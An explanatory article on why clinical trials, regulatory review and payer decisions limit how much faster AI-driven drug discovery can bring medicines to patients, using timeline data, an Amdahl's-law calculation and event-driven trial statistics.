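# Clinical trials and drug approval as limits on how fast AI can speed up medicine

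## What has to happen before a new drug reaches patients?

Clinical trials are studies that test a treatment in people. In the United States, as in most countries, a company must run a series of them and win a regulator's approval before it may sell a new drug. Getting from the first human test to approval now takes about a decade. Artificial intelligence (AI) has begun to speed up the earlier search for a molecule worth testing, but many people in drug development doubt that this will bring medicines to patients much sooner. They argue that AI can shorten thinking and design, but not the waiting that human testing requires.

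Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that better AI-designed drugs would shorten trials a great deal, perhaps to a single year. Ruxandra Teslo, who trained in genomics and writes on trial policy, replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that Amodei had confused a drug's chance of succeeding in trials with the time the trials take. A better molecule is more likely to succeed, but it does not make patients enroll or their diseases progress any faster. Wendy Netter Epstein, a law professor, and Sarfaraz Niazi, a drug developer, argue similarly in the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* that once AI finds promising molecules in a fraction of the time, testing and approval limit how quickly new drugs reach patients.

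We can see where the waiting occurs by following one imaginary drug from start to finish. Suppose a company wants to treat osteoporosis, the loss of bone that leaves many older people, mostly women after menopause, prone to fractures.

### Before the first human test

The company's biologists first choose a target, usually a protein whose activity they believe drives the disease. Here it might be a protein that promotes the breakdown of bone. If they are wrong about the target's role in human biology, good chemistry cannot make the drug work. Epstein and Niazi give the example of an Alzheimer's mechanism that looks convincing in a model but that nobody has shown to alter the disease in people. They argue that an algorithm's prediction, however confident, cannot substitute for a real trial of a drug aimed at such a target.

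Chemists then look for a molecule that blocks the protein, that the body can absorb and that a factory can make reliably. They design candidates, make some of them, test those on proteins and cells, and use the results to design the next batch. AI is useful here because a model can propose and discard candidates far faster than a chemist can make them.

Researchers test the best candidates in animals to see whether they work in a living body. Osteoporosis has an unusually good animal test. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after menopause, and Teslo notes that their response to a drug predicts the human response well. Toxicologists also give each drug to several species to learn what it damages and at what dose, so that the company can choose a low enough dose for the first human volunteer.

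As a forecast of what will happen in people, animal studies are much weaker for most diseases. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, cite an estimate that animal tests identify only 19% of serious human side effects. (NAMs are "new approach methodologies", ways of testing drugs without animals. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that develop or campaign for them, so they are not neutral on this point.)

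Before testing a new drug in people, the company responsible for developing it, called the "sponsor", must file an investigational new drug application (IND) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that regulates medicines. According to *Step 3*, FDA's guide to clinical research, the application contains results from animal studies, manufacturing details, plans for the proposed trials and any earlier human data. Physicians, pharmacologists, chemists and statisticians at the agency review it to decide whether the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk. The agency does not assess whether the drug works until later. If the reviewers are not satisfied, they can impose a "clinical hold", which stops the trial from starting, but they seldom do.

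An institutional review board, a panel that protects research participants, must also review the same plan and approve the trial.

### Testing in people

Phase I usually involves 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, though cancer drugs are tested in patients instead. Doctors raise the dose in steps to learn how much a person can tolerate, watch for side effects, and take blood samples to see how the body absorbs and clears the drug.

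In Phase II, doctors give the drug to up to several hundred people who have the disease. For the osteoporosis drug, they would compare doses and scan patients' bones to see whether density rises. The FDA says trials of this size are too small to show whether a drug is beneficial. The sponsor uses the results to decide whether a bigger trial is worth paying for and how to design it. Teslo calls this kind of early work "learning" and contrasts it with the "validation" that comes next.

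Phase III is the validation stage. Its central study is the pivotal trial, whose result the sponsor relies on when it applies for approval. The FDA says Phase III trials usually have 300 to 3,000 participants, but according to Teslo, osteoporosis trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000. The sponsor pays for the trial and often hires a contract research organisation to manage it, while doctors at many hospitals and clinics ("sites") treat the patients. Most companies cannot afford a full trial programme. *D3 Receptor-Targeted Cariprazine*, an account of how one psychiatric drug came to market, puts the cost at $161 million to $4.54 billion and notes that smaller companies need a partner to run a programme globally.

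Several terms matter from here on, and the osteoporosis trial gives each of them a concrete meaning.

- **Endpoint.** This is the outcome that the trial measures to judge whether the drug works. In the glossary of the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a proper definition covers what investigators assess, when, and with which tools. "Fewer fractures" is too vague. "A new spinal fracture visible on an X-ray at a scheduled visit" would do.
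- **Surrogate endpoint.** Some trials use a laboratory or imaging measure in place of how patients feel, function or survive. Bone density is one. Nobody feels their bone density, but it can stand in for fractures if a change in density reliably predicts a change in fractures. Under a route called accelerated approval, FDA can sometimes act on such a measure and require proof of benefit afterwards.
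- **Enrolment.** Staff at the sites have to find, screen and sign up the patients. Many people with osteoporosis will not qualify, and some who qualify will say no.
- **Randomisation.** A computer assigns each patient by chance to the new drug or to a comparison group, which gets a placebo or an existing treatment.
- **Follow-up.** This is the time for which doctors observe patients after treatment starts.

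Randomisation is the main reason a trial can show that a drug works. If doctors chose who got the drug, they might favour their sturdier or frailer patients, and a difference in fractures could reflect that choice. Assigning patients at random tends to make the two groups similar, even in characteristics nobody has thought to measure. Any difference at the end then comes from either the drug or luck, and statisticians can calculate how often luck alone would produce a difference that big. Where possible, trials are also "double-blind", meaning that neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug, so that their hopes don't affect the results.

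Chance is also why these trials are large. Most people in either group will not break a bone during the trial, and statisticians can compare the groups only once enough fractures have happened.

### The application, the review and the bill

If the results are good, the sponsor compiles everything it has learned from laboratory work and patient trials into a new drug application. FDA's reviewers examine the data and may consult a committee of outside experts. US law requires "substantial evidence" that the drug has the effect its maker claims. Reviewers must separately conclude that the drug is safe for its intended use and that its benefits outweigh its risks, according to a summary of FDA guidance by the CITI Program, which trains research staff.

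Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* reports that since February 2026 the FDA's default has been to require one large controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence of other kinds, which the law had allowed since 1997. Older descriptions of this stage, including the FDA's own *Step 3*, are out of date in saying that a sponsor needs two such trials. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that one was already the most common number of studies behind an approval from 2017.

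Approval lets the company sell the drug, but it can still reach very few people if insurers or health services won't pay for it. In the United States, private insurers and public programmes such as Medicare decide what they will cover and on what terms. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence judges whether a drug's benefits justify its cost to the health service. Payers want to know whether the new drug is enough of an improvement on existing treatments to justify the extra money. For osteoporosis, the existing treatments include cheap generic drugs, and a trial against placebo doesn't show whether a new drug works better than they do.

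### Why companies have to prove that a drug works

The US has required companies to prove that new drugs work since 1962, when a disaster over drug safety helped the requirement pass. Thalidomide, a sedative sold in more than 40 countries, in some cases for morning sickness, caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects, many of them missing or stunted limbs. A 1938 US law already required companies to show that a drug was safe, and Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at FDA, had refused to approve thalidomide because the evidence read more like testimonials than clinical data. FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, by the agency's historian John Swann, recounts that Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices since 1959, where a former company executive remarked that some products just didn't work. Kefauver's bill lacked support until he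 and his staff leaked the story of Kelsey and thalidomide to the *Washington Post*. Congress passed it unanimously in October 1962. According to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, the law required manufacturers to prove effectiveness through adequate and well-controlled studies before selling a drug. Swann says that over time this came to mean randomised, double-blind trials. Another FDA history explains that "no drug is truly safe unless it is also effective". Nearly every drug harms someone, and an ineffective one has no benefit to justify that harm.

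The failure rate is a better argument for the rule than the history. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Filipova and colleagues pooled 25 publications covering trials from 1963 to 2017 and found an average failure rate of about 91% for the 2010s, much the same as in the 1960s, with a dip to about 80% in the 1980s. The early figures rest on small surveys and many of the datasets overlap, so the dip may not mean much. In *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) also cite earlier work that put the industry benchmark at a 10% success rate, but they warn that those analyses covered short periods and had other biases.

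More recent figures are worse, and they also show where the drugs drop out. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* uses data for 2014 to 2023. In that period 47% of programmes got through Phase I, 28% of those that reached Phase II got through it, 55% got through Phase III, and 92% of those that filed for approval eventually reached the market. Multiplying gives the chance for a drug at the start of Phase I:

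0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 ≈ 0.067, or 6.7%.

Drug candidates fail most often in Phase II, when doctors first test closely whether the drug helps patients. Very few fail at regulatory review.

Companies drop some drug programmes for commercial reasons, but Filipova and colleagues attribute about 77% of failures to biological causes, mostly lack of benefit or safety problems. They count undisclosed reasons as non-biological, so the true share could be higher. Nearly all of these drugs had looked good enough in the laboratory and in animals to attract heavy investment. A regulator who approved drugs at that stage would mostly approve failures. The case against such early approval would weaken if AI became much better at picking drugs that are safe and effective, but someone would first have to demonstrate that improvement in people.

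### Three kinds of delay

The imaginary drug has spent about a decade in trials and review, and some causes of that delay can be reduced more than others.

Some of the time this takes is biological, and more staff or computers can't shorten it. Bone rebuilds slowly, researchers have to wait for fractures to occur, and some side effects appear only after long use.

Operational delay is the time people and organisations take for tasks such as negotiating contracts with hospitals, finding patients, shipping temperature-sensitive vials and raising money for the next trial. In FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), Karim Mikhail, a senior FDA official, lists site contracting, enrolment and trial activation among the bottlenecks. AI can already help with some of this work. Teslo mentions matching patients to trials, choosing sites and drafting documents, but she expects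 the gains to stay marginal without regulatory reform.

Regulatory delay is the time spent following rules or waiting for reviews. FDA takes time to review the IND and the final application, but sponsors can also lose time before they submit anything. Mikhail writes that existing guidance was not written specifically for Phase I trials, so sponsors cannot tell how much data the agency needs and prepare too much for fear of a clinical hold.

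The categories overlap. A rule requires the ethics board's approval, but how soon the approval comes depends on how the board organises its work. The long wait for fractures is even harder to classify, because it depends on both how soon patients' bones break and what evidence the regulator requires. Where the regulator will accept a change in bone density instead, much of that wait disappears, even though the disease is the same.

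## How much of the time is spent in trials and review?

Most estimates of how long a new drug spends in trials and review fall between eight and ten years. The time varies enormously from drug to drug, but some of the spread in the estimates comes from differences in what researchers count. The figure matters for AI because faster discovery can shorten only the years before the first human test.

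### From the first human test to approval

*Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest measurement of the time from the start of the first human study to approval for sale. The median was 8.3 years for drugs with a new active ingredient that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020, and it hardly changed over the decade. Brown and colleagues worked from the FDA's review documents and found a start date for 405 of the 440 drugs, usually the date of the original investigational new drug application (IND).

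Individual drugs took from under 5 years to over 20. The fastest was osimertinib, a lung cancer drug, which took 984 days with accelerated approval. Elexacaftor, for cystic fibrosis, took 1,043 days without it. Its maker, Vertex, had already brought three drugs for the same disease to market, each after more than 2,000 days in clinical development. Brown and colleagues attribute elexacaftor's speed to experience and to less uncertainty about what the regulator would want.

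Drugs with "orphan" status, which the FDA gives to treatments for rare diseases, go through smaller trials than most. Yet the researchers found that these drugs took about a year and a half longer than others, after adjusting for other factors. Patients with rare diseases are hard to find, and doctors may not know how the disease progresses without treatment or what a trial should measure.

All of these drugs were approved, so 8.3 years is how long a successful drug takes, not how long a company spends on a typical candidate. The data are also old. A drug approved in 2015 after the median wait had entered trials around 2007, before anyone was designing drugs with modern AI.

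More recent figures come from IQVIA, which runs trials for drug makers and sells data about them. Its *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) gives a median of 10 years for 2025. Brian O'Dwyer, IQVIA's head of global clinical development, gives 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024 in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026).

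IQVIA calls this the "end-to-end" duration, but it excludes discovery. It runs from the start of Phase I to regulatory approval, according to Roland (2025), in *Global Trends in R&D 2025*, an article on the previous year's edition of the same report. So IQVIA measures nearly the same period as Brown and colleagues, but it counts programmes, each of which is one drug for one disease. A drug being tested for both lung and breast cancer counts as two programmes. Brown and colleagues counted each drug once, at its first US approval. The gap between 8.3 and 10 years is therefore poor evidence that development has slowed by that much.

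The year-to-year changes also need caution, because the figures can be revised. Roland's article put the 2024 figure at 9.3 years, but IQVIA has since revised it to 8.9, which increases the 2025 rise from 0.7 years to 1.1. IQVIA's figures better support the conclusion that clinical development takes nine or ten years and was no shorter in 2025 than in 2022. They are weaker evidence that something suddenly went wrong in 2025.

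Enrolment is one of two parts of the total that IQVIA reports separately and that sponsors might be able to shorten. Its median length rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 months in 2025 (the next section explains why it is slow). Part of that rise may reflect a change in the mix of trials. According to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), cancer trials enrolled patients faster than before, but they also made up a larger share of the trials that finished enrolling. Because cancer trials are slower to enrol than most, a larger share of them raises the median even if no trial has become slower.

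The between-trial interval, the time between the end of one trial of a drug and the start of its next, grew by three months in 2025. Its total length depends heavily on the definition. Roland put it at 17 months across a whole programme in 2024, down from 32 months in 2022. IQVIA Institute (2024) reported that new drugs spent on average 45% of their development time in the "white space" between trials. Seventeen months is only about 15% of the total development time of 9.3 years, and even 32 months is only about a quarter of the 2022 total, so the two reports must be measuring different things.

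In the 2024 report, white space is the time from the start of one phase to the start of the next, minus the time from the trial's start to its "primary completion", when staff collect the last data on the main endpoint. It can include analysing results, planning the next trial, consulting regulators and raising money, as well as waiting. White space was 13% of the total for rare cancers and 59% for cardiovascular disease. Whichever definition one uses, a good part of the decade passes with no trial collecting the data that will decide whether the drug succeeds.

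### The years before and after the first human test

To work out what share of the time spent on a drug comes after the first human test, we also need to know how long the earlier work takes. The usual source is an old paper, *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly. It models the cost of a new drug using industry benchmarks and Lilly's own data, and assigns a typical duration to each stage of a successful project.

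| Stage | What happens | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Target to hit | Chemists look for molecules that act on the target | 1.0 |
| Hit to lead | They pick and improve the most promising ones | 1.5 |
| Lead optimisation | They refine these into a drug candidate | 2.0 |
| Preclinical | Researchers test the candidate in animals and prepare for human trials | 1.0 |
| **Before human trials** | | **5.5** |
| Phase I | First tests of safety and dose | 1.5 |
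| Phase II | First tests of benefit in patients | 2.5 |
| Phase III | Large trials to prove benefit | 2.5 |
| Submission to launch | Regulators review the drug and the company launches it | 1.5 |
| **Trials and review** | | **8.0** |
| **Total** | | **13.5** |

On these numbers, 59% of the time, or eight years, comes after the first human test. Trials take 6.5 of those years, and review and launch take the other 1.5.

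The table is still a reasonably good rough guide. Boehringer Ingelheim's *How We Discover Our Innovative Medicines* (2023) gives four to five years for discovery, six to eight for development and one to two for registration. The total is 11 to 15 years, with a split similar to the table's.

Other evidence suggests that the whole path may now be somewhat longer than 13.5 years. IQVIA Institute's 2024 report put the median time from a drug's first patent or first human trial, whichever came earlier, to its US launch at 13.3 years for drugs launched in 2023. Drug Store News reported that IQVIA's median from first patent to launch was 14 years for drugs launched in 2024. Companies usually apply for a patent once they have a molecule worth protecting, so counting from the patent usually leaves out early discovery work that Paul and colleagues include.

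Even their timeline starts only after a company has chosen a target. It leaves out the biological research behind that choice, which can take university laboratories many years.

### What faster discovery can save

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation cannot cut the total below the time taken by the other parts. The rule, now known as Amdahl's law, applies to any process whose steps follow one another:

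Speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the faster part used to take, and s is how many times faster it has become. For Paul and colleagues' drug, the years before human trials make up 5.5 of 13.5, so p is about 0.41. If AI makes that work ten times faster, s is 10:

Speedup = 1 / (0.59 + 0.041) ≈ 1.6

Making discovery ten times faster cuts it from 5.5 years to 0.55. The clinical stage still takes eight years, so the drug arrives after 8.55 years instead of 13.5. Even if discovery took no time, the drug would still take eight years, an overall speedup of about 1.7 times.

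The same sum with other estimates of clinical time gives much the same answer.

| Source of clinical years | Total now | Discovery ten times faster | Instant discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul and colleagues: 8.0 | 13.5 years | 8.55 years (1.58×) | 8.0 years (1.69×) |
| Brown and colleagues: 8.3 | 13.8 years | 8.85 years (1.56×) | 8.3 years (1.66×) |
| IQVIA: 10.0 | 15.5 years | 10.55 years (1.47×) | 10.0 years (1.55×) |

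The lower two rows combine Paul and colleagues' 5.5 years before human trials with clinical times from quite different sets of drugs, so their second decimal place isn't reliable. But every row leads to the same conclusion. Making discovery ten times faster saves about five years, which is a lot for someone who is ill, and any further speedup saves at most about another half a year.

### What the calculation leaves out

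Amdahl's law limits how soon one drug can arrive, but not how many drugs can go through trials at the same time. Suppose a laboratory can now produce ten candidates for a disease in the time it once needed for one, and each has the 6.7% chance of reaching the market that Norstella's figures imply. The chance that at least one reaches the market is then 1 − 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%.

The wait is still eight years or more, but patients are far more likely to get a new drug. The 50% estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the candidates fail independently. Ten molecules that block the same wrong protein would probably all fail. Testing ten drugs at once would also require enough patients, hospitals and money.

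The calculation assumes that a company's first drug succeeds. If that drug instead fails at the end of Phase II, and the company starts over and succeeds with its second, patients wait 23 years. On Paul and colleagues' durations, the failure takes 9.5 years and the success 13.5. With discovery ten times faster, the failure takes 4.55 years and the success 8.55, about 13 in all. The speedup is 1.8 instead of 1.6, because discovery takes up a larger share of an attempt that ends early.

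Avoiding the failure would help even more. If AI both sped up discovery and picked the right drug the first time, the wait would fall from 23 years to 8.55. Companies often pursue several candidates at once and rivals don't wait for each other, so real delays from failure are usually shorter than in this example. Still, a higher success rate could bring treatments sooner even if each trial took as long as before.

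The formula assumes that trials and review take a fixed eight years. Whether they must is the main dispute in the rest of this subject. Once discovery takes only 0.55 years, trials and review make up 94% of the total time. Halving them would bring the total down to 4.55 years, about a third of the original 13.5. Speeding up discovery alone can't match that, because the eight years would remain.

If finding the target took ten years of basic research, the true total was 23.5 years. If AI made that research ten times faster too, the total would fall to 9.55 years, a speedup of about 2.5. Eight of those years would still be trials and review. People who expect AI to transform biology often have this longer history in mind, while people who study drug development tend to start counting at the target, so they can disagree about the speedup while agreeing about the trials.

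The eight-year figure is specific to medicine. AI research doesn't need patients, so the length of clinical trials doesn't limit how fast AI itself improves.

### Estimates for biomedical research as a whole

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), based mainly at the Medical University of Vienna, applied the same kind of reasoning to laboratory science in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* They divided a research project into nine tasks, from reading the literature through experiments to publishing a paper. They then searched for figures on how much AI and laboratory automation had sped up each task, and found 20 in 16 publications.

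The figures fell into two clusters. One was below 3x, and the other was above 10x for physical tasks and above 50x for cognitive tasks. The researchers used the lower cluster to estimate that the AI of 2025 could make research about twice as fast. They used the upper cluster to set a scenario for much more capable future systems, with speedups of 25x for physical tasks and 100x for cognitive tasks.

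The large speedup figures come from narrow tasks under favourable conditions. In one task, an AI system wrote an encyclopaedia-style article in 8 minutes, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. Several of the other figures are companies' claims about their own products. Hebenstreit and colleagues also warn that laboratory robots get much of their advantage from running many experiments in parallel, so a large gain in throughput may not make any one project much shorter.

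Their formula for the length of a project is Amdahl's law in other words:

Total time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor) + non-compressible time

They apply it to an imaginary 36-month project with 24 months of cognitive work and 12 of physical work, including three months of biological waiting that nothing can shorten. With the future system, the cognitive work takes about a quarter of a month, the other nine months of physical work take 0.36 months, and the biological wait still takes three. The whole project shrinks to 3.6 months, and the biological wait grows from 8% of the total to 83%.

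The team then asked eight senior biomedical researchers whether the estimates for future AI were plausible for projects they had led. All seven who answered about designing experiments thought the estimate was too high, and seven of eight thought the same about carrying out experiments and generating hypotheses. They found large gains more plausible for ethics approval and preparing manuscripts. All eight expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit. Eight people are too small a sample to be conclusive, and they were judging systems that nobody had built. But some of their reasons were concrete, such as one researcher's point that measuring a treatment's effects after three months takes three months.

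Clinical trials were not among the nine tasks, so the 25x and 100x figures are not forecasts for medicines. Hebenstreit and colleagues mention the duration of trials only as one of the natural limits on acceleration, and their example of a tenfold gain has three months of fixed time, whereas trials and review take about eight years. If everything before the first human test went 100 times faster, the 5.5 years it takes would become about three weeks, but the drug would still take a little over eight years. Speeding up discovery a hundredfold instead of tenfold matters a great deal to a laboratory, but it would get the drug to patients only about six months sooner.

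### After approval

The timelines from Brown and colleagues and from IQVIA end at approval, but many patients then have to wait while their health system decides whether to pay for the drug.

In *From patent to patient* (2020), Sharpe, Hoey and colleagues at the Institute of Cancer Research in London studied the 97 cancer drugs that the European Medicines Agency licensed between 2000 and 2016. They measured the time from each drug's first patent to the final decision by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) on whether the National Health Service (NHS) in England should use it.

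| Step | Drugs licensed 2000–2008 | Drugs licensed 2009–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Patent to registration of the Phase I trial (median) | 2 years | 3 years |
| Registration of Phase I to European licence (mean) | 7.7 years | 9.0 years |
| Licence to start of NICE's appraisal (mean) | 21 months | 6.5 months |
| NICE's appraisal (mean) | 16.7 months | 16.0 months |
| **Patent to NICE's verdict (mean)** | **12.8 years** | **14.0 years** |

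NICE began its appraisals much sooner in the later period, which cut more than a year from the wait after licensing. The total time still rose, because drugs took longer to get through trials and licensing. That rise could be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.7 years to a rise of 3.2 years. The increase in time from Phase I to the licence is better established, with an interval of 0.2 to 2.5 years.

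Sharpe and colleagues also graded the drugs by how innovative they were, and found that highly innovative drugs took an average of 14.3 years from patent to decision, compared with 11.1 years for those that added little to an existing class. These averages give little reason to expect that drugs with new mechanisms will move through the system faster because they are new.

More recent figures cover all kinds of medicine and most of Europe. The European Federation of Pharmaceutical Industries and Associations (EFPIA), the drug industry's trade body, commissions an annual survey from IQVIA. The latest, *EFPIA Patients W.A.I.T. Indicator 2025 Survey* (Newton, Stoddart and colleagues, 2026), covers 168 medicines that won EU-wide approval between 2021 and 2024. In the average EU country, a medicine took 597 days to get from that approval to the list of drugs the public system pays for, up from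 504 days in the 2019 survey. Adding the 597 days to Paul and colleagues' 13.5 years gives a total of about 15 years. Even if discovery were instant, well over nine of those years would remain.

The survey stops counting the wait before patients receive a medicine. The health economics organisation OHE explains in *How long are patients WAITing for new treatments?* that a medicine counts as available once the public system recommends it or agrees to fund it. In England, local health services then have up to 90 days to fund it, or less for cancer drugs. The average wait also leaves out medicines that are not yet available, and on average 49% of the 168 were not available at all in EU countries in January 2026. Some of those will become available later, after longer waits than the ones in the average.

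The 597 days include any time a company spends deciding whether to seek payment in a country and preparing its case, so governments are not responsible for all of the delay. EFPIA has an interest in how people read the figures, since it is campaigning for higher spending on medicines and for patients to get new drugs from the day of approval, while talks about payment continue.

England does better than the EU average. Its public system covers 61% of the 168 medicines, and Pharmacy Business reports a gap of 332 days between UK approval and a decision on access. EFPIA's *Patients in Europe waiting longer for new medicines as inequality grows* (2026) reports median waits within the EU ranging from 56 days in Germany to 1,201 days in Romania. Every EU country shares the same approval date for these medicines, so this three-year difference is not due to biology. EFPIA blames slow procedures,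 disagreement over what evidence a company must provide, and budgets that are too small.

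## What decides how long a trial takes?

Large trials take years mainly because hospitals have to find enough patients, and then enough has to happen to those patients for doctors to see whether the drug made a difference. Better organisation can shorten the search for patients but can't make a disease progress faster, although enrolling more patients can partly make up for slow progression.

### The parts of a trial's calendar

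The table shows what happens in each part of a pivotal trial and whether that part's length depends mainly on biology, how people organise the work, or rules.

| Part | What happens | What mainly sets its length |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol and contracts | The sponsor writes the trial plan, gets it through regulators and ethics boards, and agrees terms with each hospital | Operational and regulatory |
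| Opening sites | Hospitals train staff and take delivery of the drug | Operational |
| Enrolment | Sites find, screen and sign up patients | Operational, within the number of people who have the disease |
| Treatment | Patients take the drug for long enough to feel its effects | Biological |
| Follow-up | Doctors watch for outcomes and side effects | Biological, with a regulatory minimum |
| Data cleaning and analysis | Staff correct the records, then statisticians compare the groups | Operational |

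Sponsors negotiate with hospitals one by one, and a large trial needs many of them. The pivotal trial of denosumab, an antibody that slows bone loss, ran at 214 centres, according to *The Effect of Three or Six Years of Denosumab Exposure*. One slow hospital doesn't delay the others, but each can enrol patients only once it opens as a trial site, so enrolment usually starts slowly.

Enrolment is the easiest part to quantify, and IQVIA's median for 2025 was just over 16 months. Treatment and follow-up times vary with the disease. Women in the denosumab trial had an injection every six months for three years. A trial that enrolled for 16 months and then followed its last patient for three years would take more than four years, plus time for contracts beforehand and data cleaning afterwards.

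Data cleaning is slow because a trial's result can depend on small details. Staff compare the trial's records with patients' medical files and track down missing test results. In an osteoporosis trial, specialists may also recheck X-rays to confirm that a fracture is new. Much of this is paperwork that AI could speed up, but patients would still need three years of injections.

### How many events does a trial need?

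Suppose a trial of 8,000 people ends with three fractures in the placebo group and two in the drug group. The drug group had a third fewer fractures, but luck could easily explain the difference. Although the trial was huge, the comparison depends on only five events.

For this reason many large trials are event-driven. As *Event-Driven Type Design for Clinical Trials With Recurrent Events* explains, the planners set a target number of events, and the statisticians analyse the results once the trial has reached it. When the two groups are the same size, the target is:

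Events needed = 4(z₁ + z₂)² / (ln HR)²

- **HR** is the hazard ratio that the sponsor wants the trial to be able to detect, meaning the rate of bad outcomes on the drug divided by the rate without it. A hazard ratio of 0.8 means that the drug prevents a fifth of them.
- **ln** is the natural logarithm. A useless drug has a hazard ratio of 1, and ln 1 is 0, so a drug with a small effect puts a number close to zero on the bottom of the fraction and the target becomes very large.
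- **z₁** sets how strictly the trial guards against a false positive. For the usual two-sided 5% test it is 1.96. If the drug did nothing, luck would push the result more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, in either direction, only 5% of the time. (The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance.)
- **z₂** sets the statistical power, the chance of detecting the benefit if it is real. It is 1.28 for 90% power and 0.84 for 80%.

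The 4 comes from splitting the patients equally. With D events, roughly half in each group, the standard error of the measured ln HR is about 2/√D. For the trial to have the power its planners want, the true ln HR must be at least z₁ + z₂ standard errors from zero. Setting ln HR equal to (z₁ + z₂) × 2/√D, ignoring the minus sign, and solving for D gives the formula.

For a hazard ratio of 0.8, a 5% test and 90% power, z₁ + z₂ is 3.24 and ln HR is −0.223. The formula gives just over 844, so the trial needs 845 events. If the drug performs as hoped, about 467 of them will be in the comparison group and 378 in the drug group.

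*Empirical Comparison of Win Ratio and Joint Frailty Models* applies the same formula to a heart failure trial. The endpoint was death or a stay in hospital, and the expected hazard ratio was about 0.85. The trial would need 1,548 events for 90% power, or 1,156 for 80%. So a sponsor could cut the target by a quarter by accepting a one-in-five chance of missing a real benefit instead of one in ten. About 54% of patients would have an event during the trial, so 1,548 events would require roughly 2,900 patients. The plan allowed three years to enrol them and one more year of observation.

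The speed of enrolment and the rate of events don't appear in the formula. Oncostat's *Sample Size computation methods for survival endpoints* explains that they change how many patients a trial needs and how long it takes to reach the target number of events, but not the target itself. The formula assumes that the drug reduces the event rate by the same proportion throughout. If a drug takes six months to start working, the trial will need more events, because early events are equally likely in both groups.

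### From events to months

Suppose the sponsor enrols 500 patients a month for 16 months, for a total of 8,000. The share of patients who have an event within a year is 10% without the drug and about 8% with it.

By the end of enrolment, the average patient has been in the trial for only eight months, and the trial has recorded about 485 events. With all 8,000 patients then under observation, it records just under 60 events a month and reaches 845 about 22 months after it began.

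In the next table, one or two of these numbers change at a time, while the hazard ratio stays at 0.8 and the target stays at 845.

| Patients enrolled a month | Maximum enrolment | Yearly event rate without the drug | Months to 845 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8,000 | 10% | 22 |
| 250 | 8,000 | 10% | 30 |
| 100 | 8,000 | 10% | 49 |
| 500 | 8,000 | 5% | 37 |
| 500 | 8,000 | 2% | 82 |
| 500 | 4,000 | 10% | 34 |
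| 500 | 16,000 | 10% | 21 |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 10% | 15 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that nobody drops out, enrolment runs at full speed from the first day and the drug works fully from the first dose. They also leave out contracts and data cleaning.

Rare events do the most damage. Halving the enrolment rate adds eight months, but halving the event rate adds 15, and at 2% a year the trial takes almost seven years. (A stronger drug would need far fewer events, and a trial can sometimes stop early if the benefit is already clear.)

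Adding patients shortens a trial a lot at first and then hardly at all. Raising the maximum enrolment from 4,000 to 8,000 saves a year. Raising it again to 16,000 saves only one more month, because the trial reaches its target with about 10,600 people enrolled. To benefit from a bigger trial, the sponsor also has to enrol people faster, which means opening more sites.

If a sponsor could enrol 80,000 patients in a single day, the trial would record 845 events in about six weeks. For some drugs, that might be a fair test of whether they work. But a drug that rebuilds bone over many months would have had almost no effect by then, and nobody would know whether any benefit lasted. Doctors would also have only six weeks of safety evidence for a drug that patients might take for decades.

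### The minimum time for safety

Trials have to look for harms as well as benefits, and a rare harm may not show up at all in a trial of ordinary size. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded their fellow surgeons of the "rule of three". If a complication has not happened in n patients, and n is above 30, the true risk could still be as high as 3/n, at 95% confidence.

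To rule out a harm that affects 1 patient in 1,000, a sponsor needs to treat about 3,000 patients without seeing a case. If the risk were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases in 3,000 patients would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%.

The rule works only for harms that hardly ever happen without the drug. Strokes happen anyway, so one stroke among 3,000 treated patients doesn't show that the drug caused it, and the sponsor has to compare stroke rates in the treated and untreated groups. Suppose 1 in 1,000 untreated patients has a stroke each year and the drug doubles that rate (a hazard ratio of 2). The event formula then gives 88 strokes, which would take nearly 59,000 patient-years (59,000 people for one year, or half as many for two). Few companies could run a trial of that size before approval.

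Regulators ask for much less. The main international standard is a guideline called ICH E1, which the US, the EU and Japan agreed in 1994. It covers drugs that people will take for more than six months for conditions that don't threaten their lives. FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) sets out the numbers:

- about 1,500 people who have taken the drug for any length of time;
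- 300 to 600 who have taken it for six months at the dose that patients will use;
- 100 who have taken it for at least a year.

The guideline is more than 30 years old, but EMA's *ICH E1 Population exposure* still lists it as the current version.

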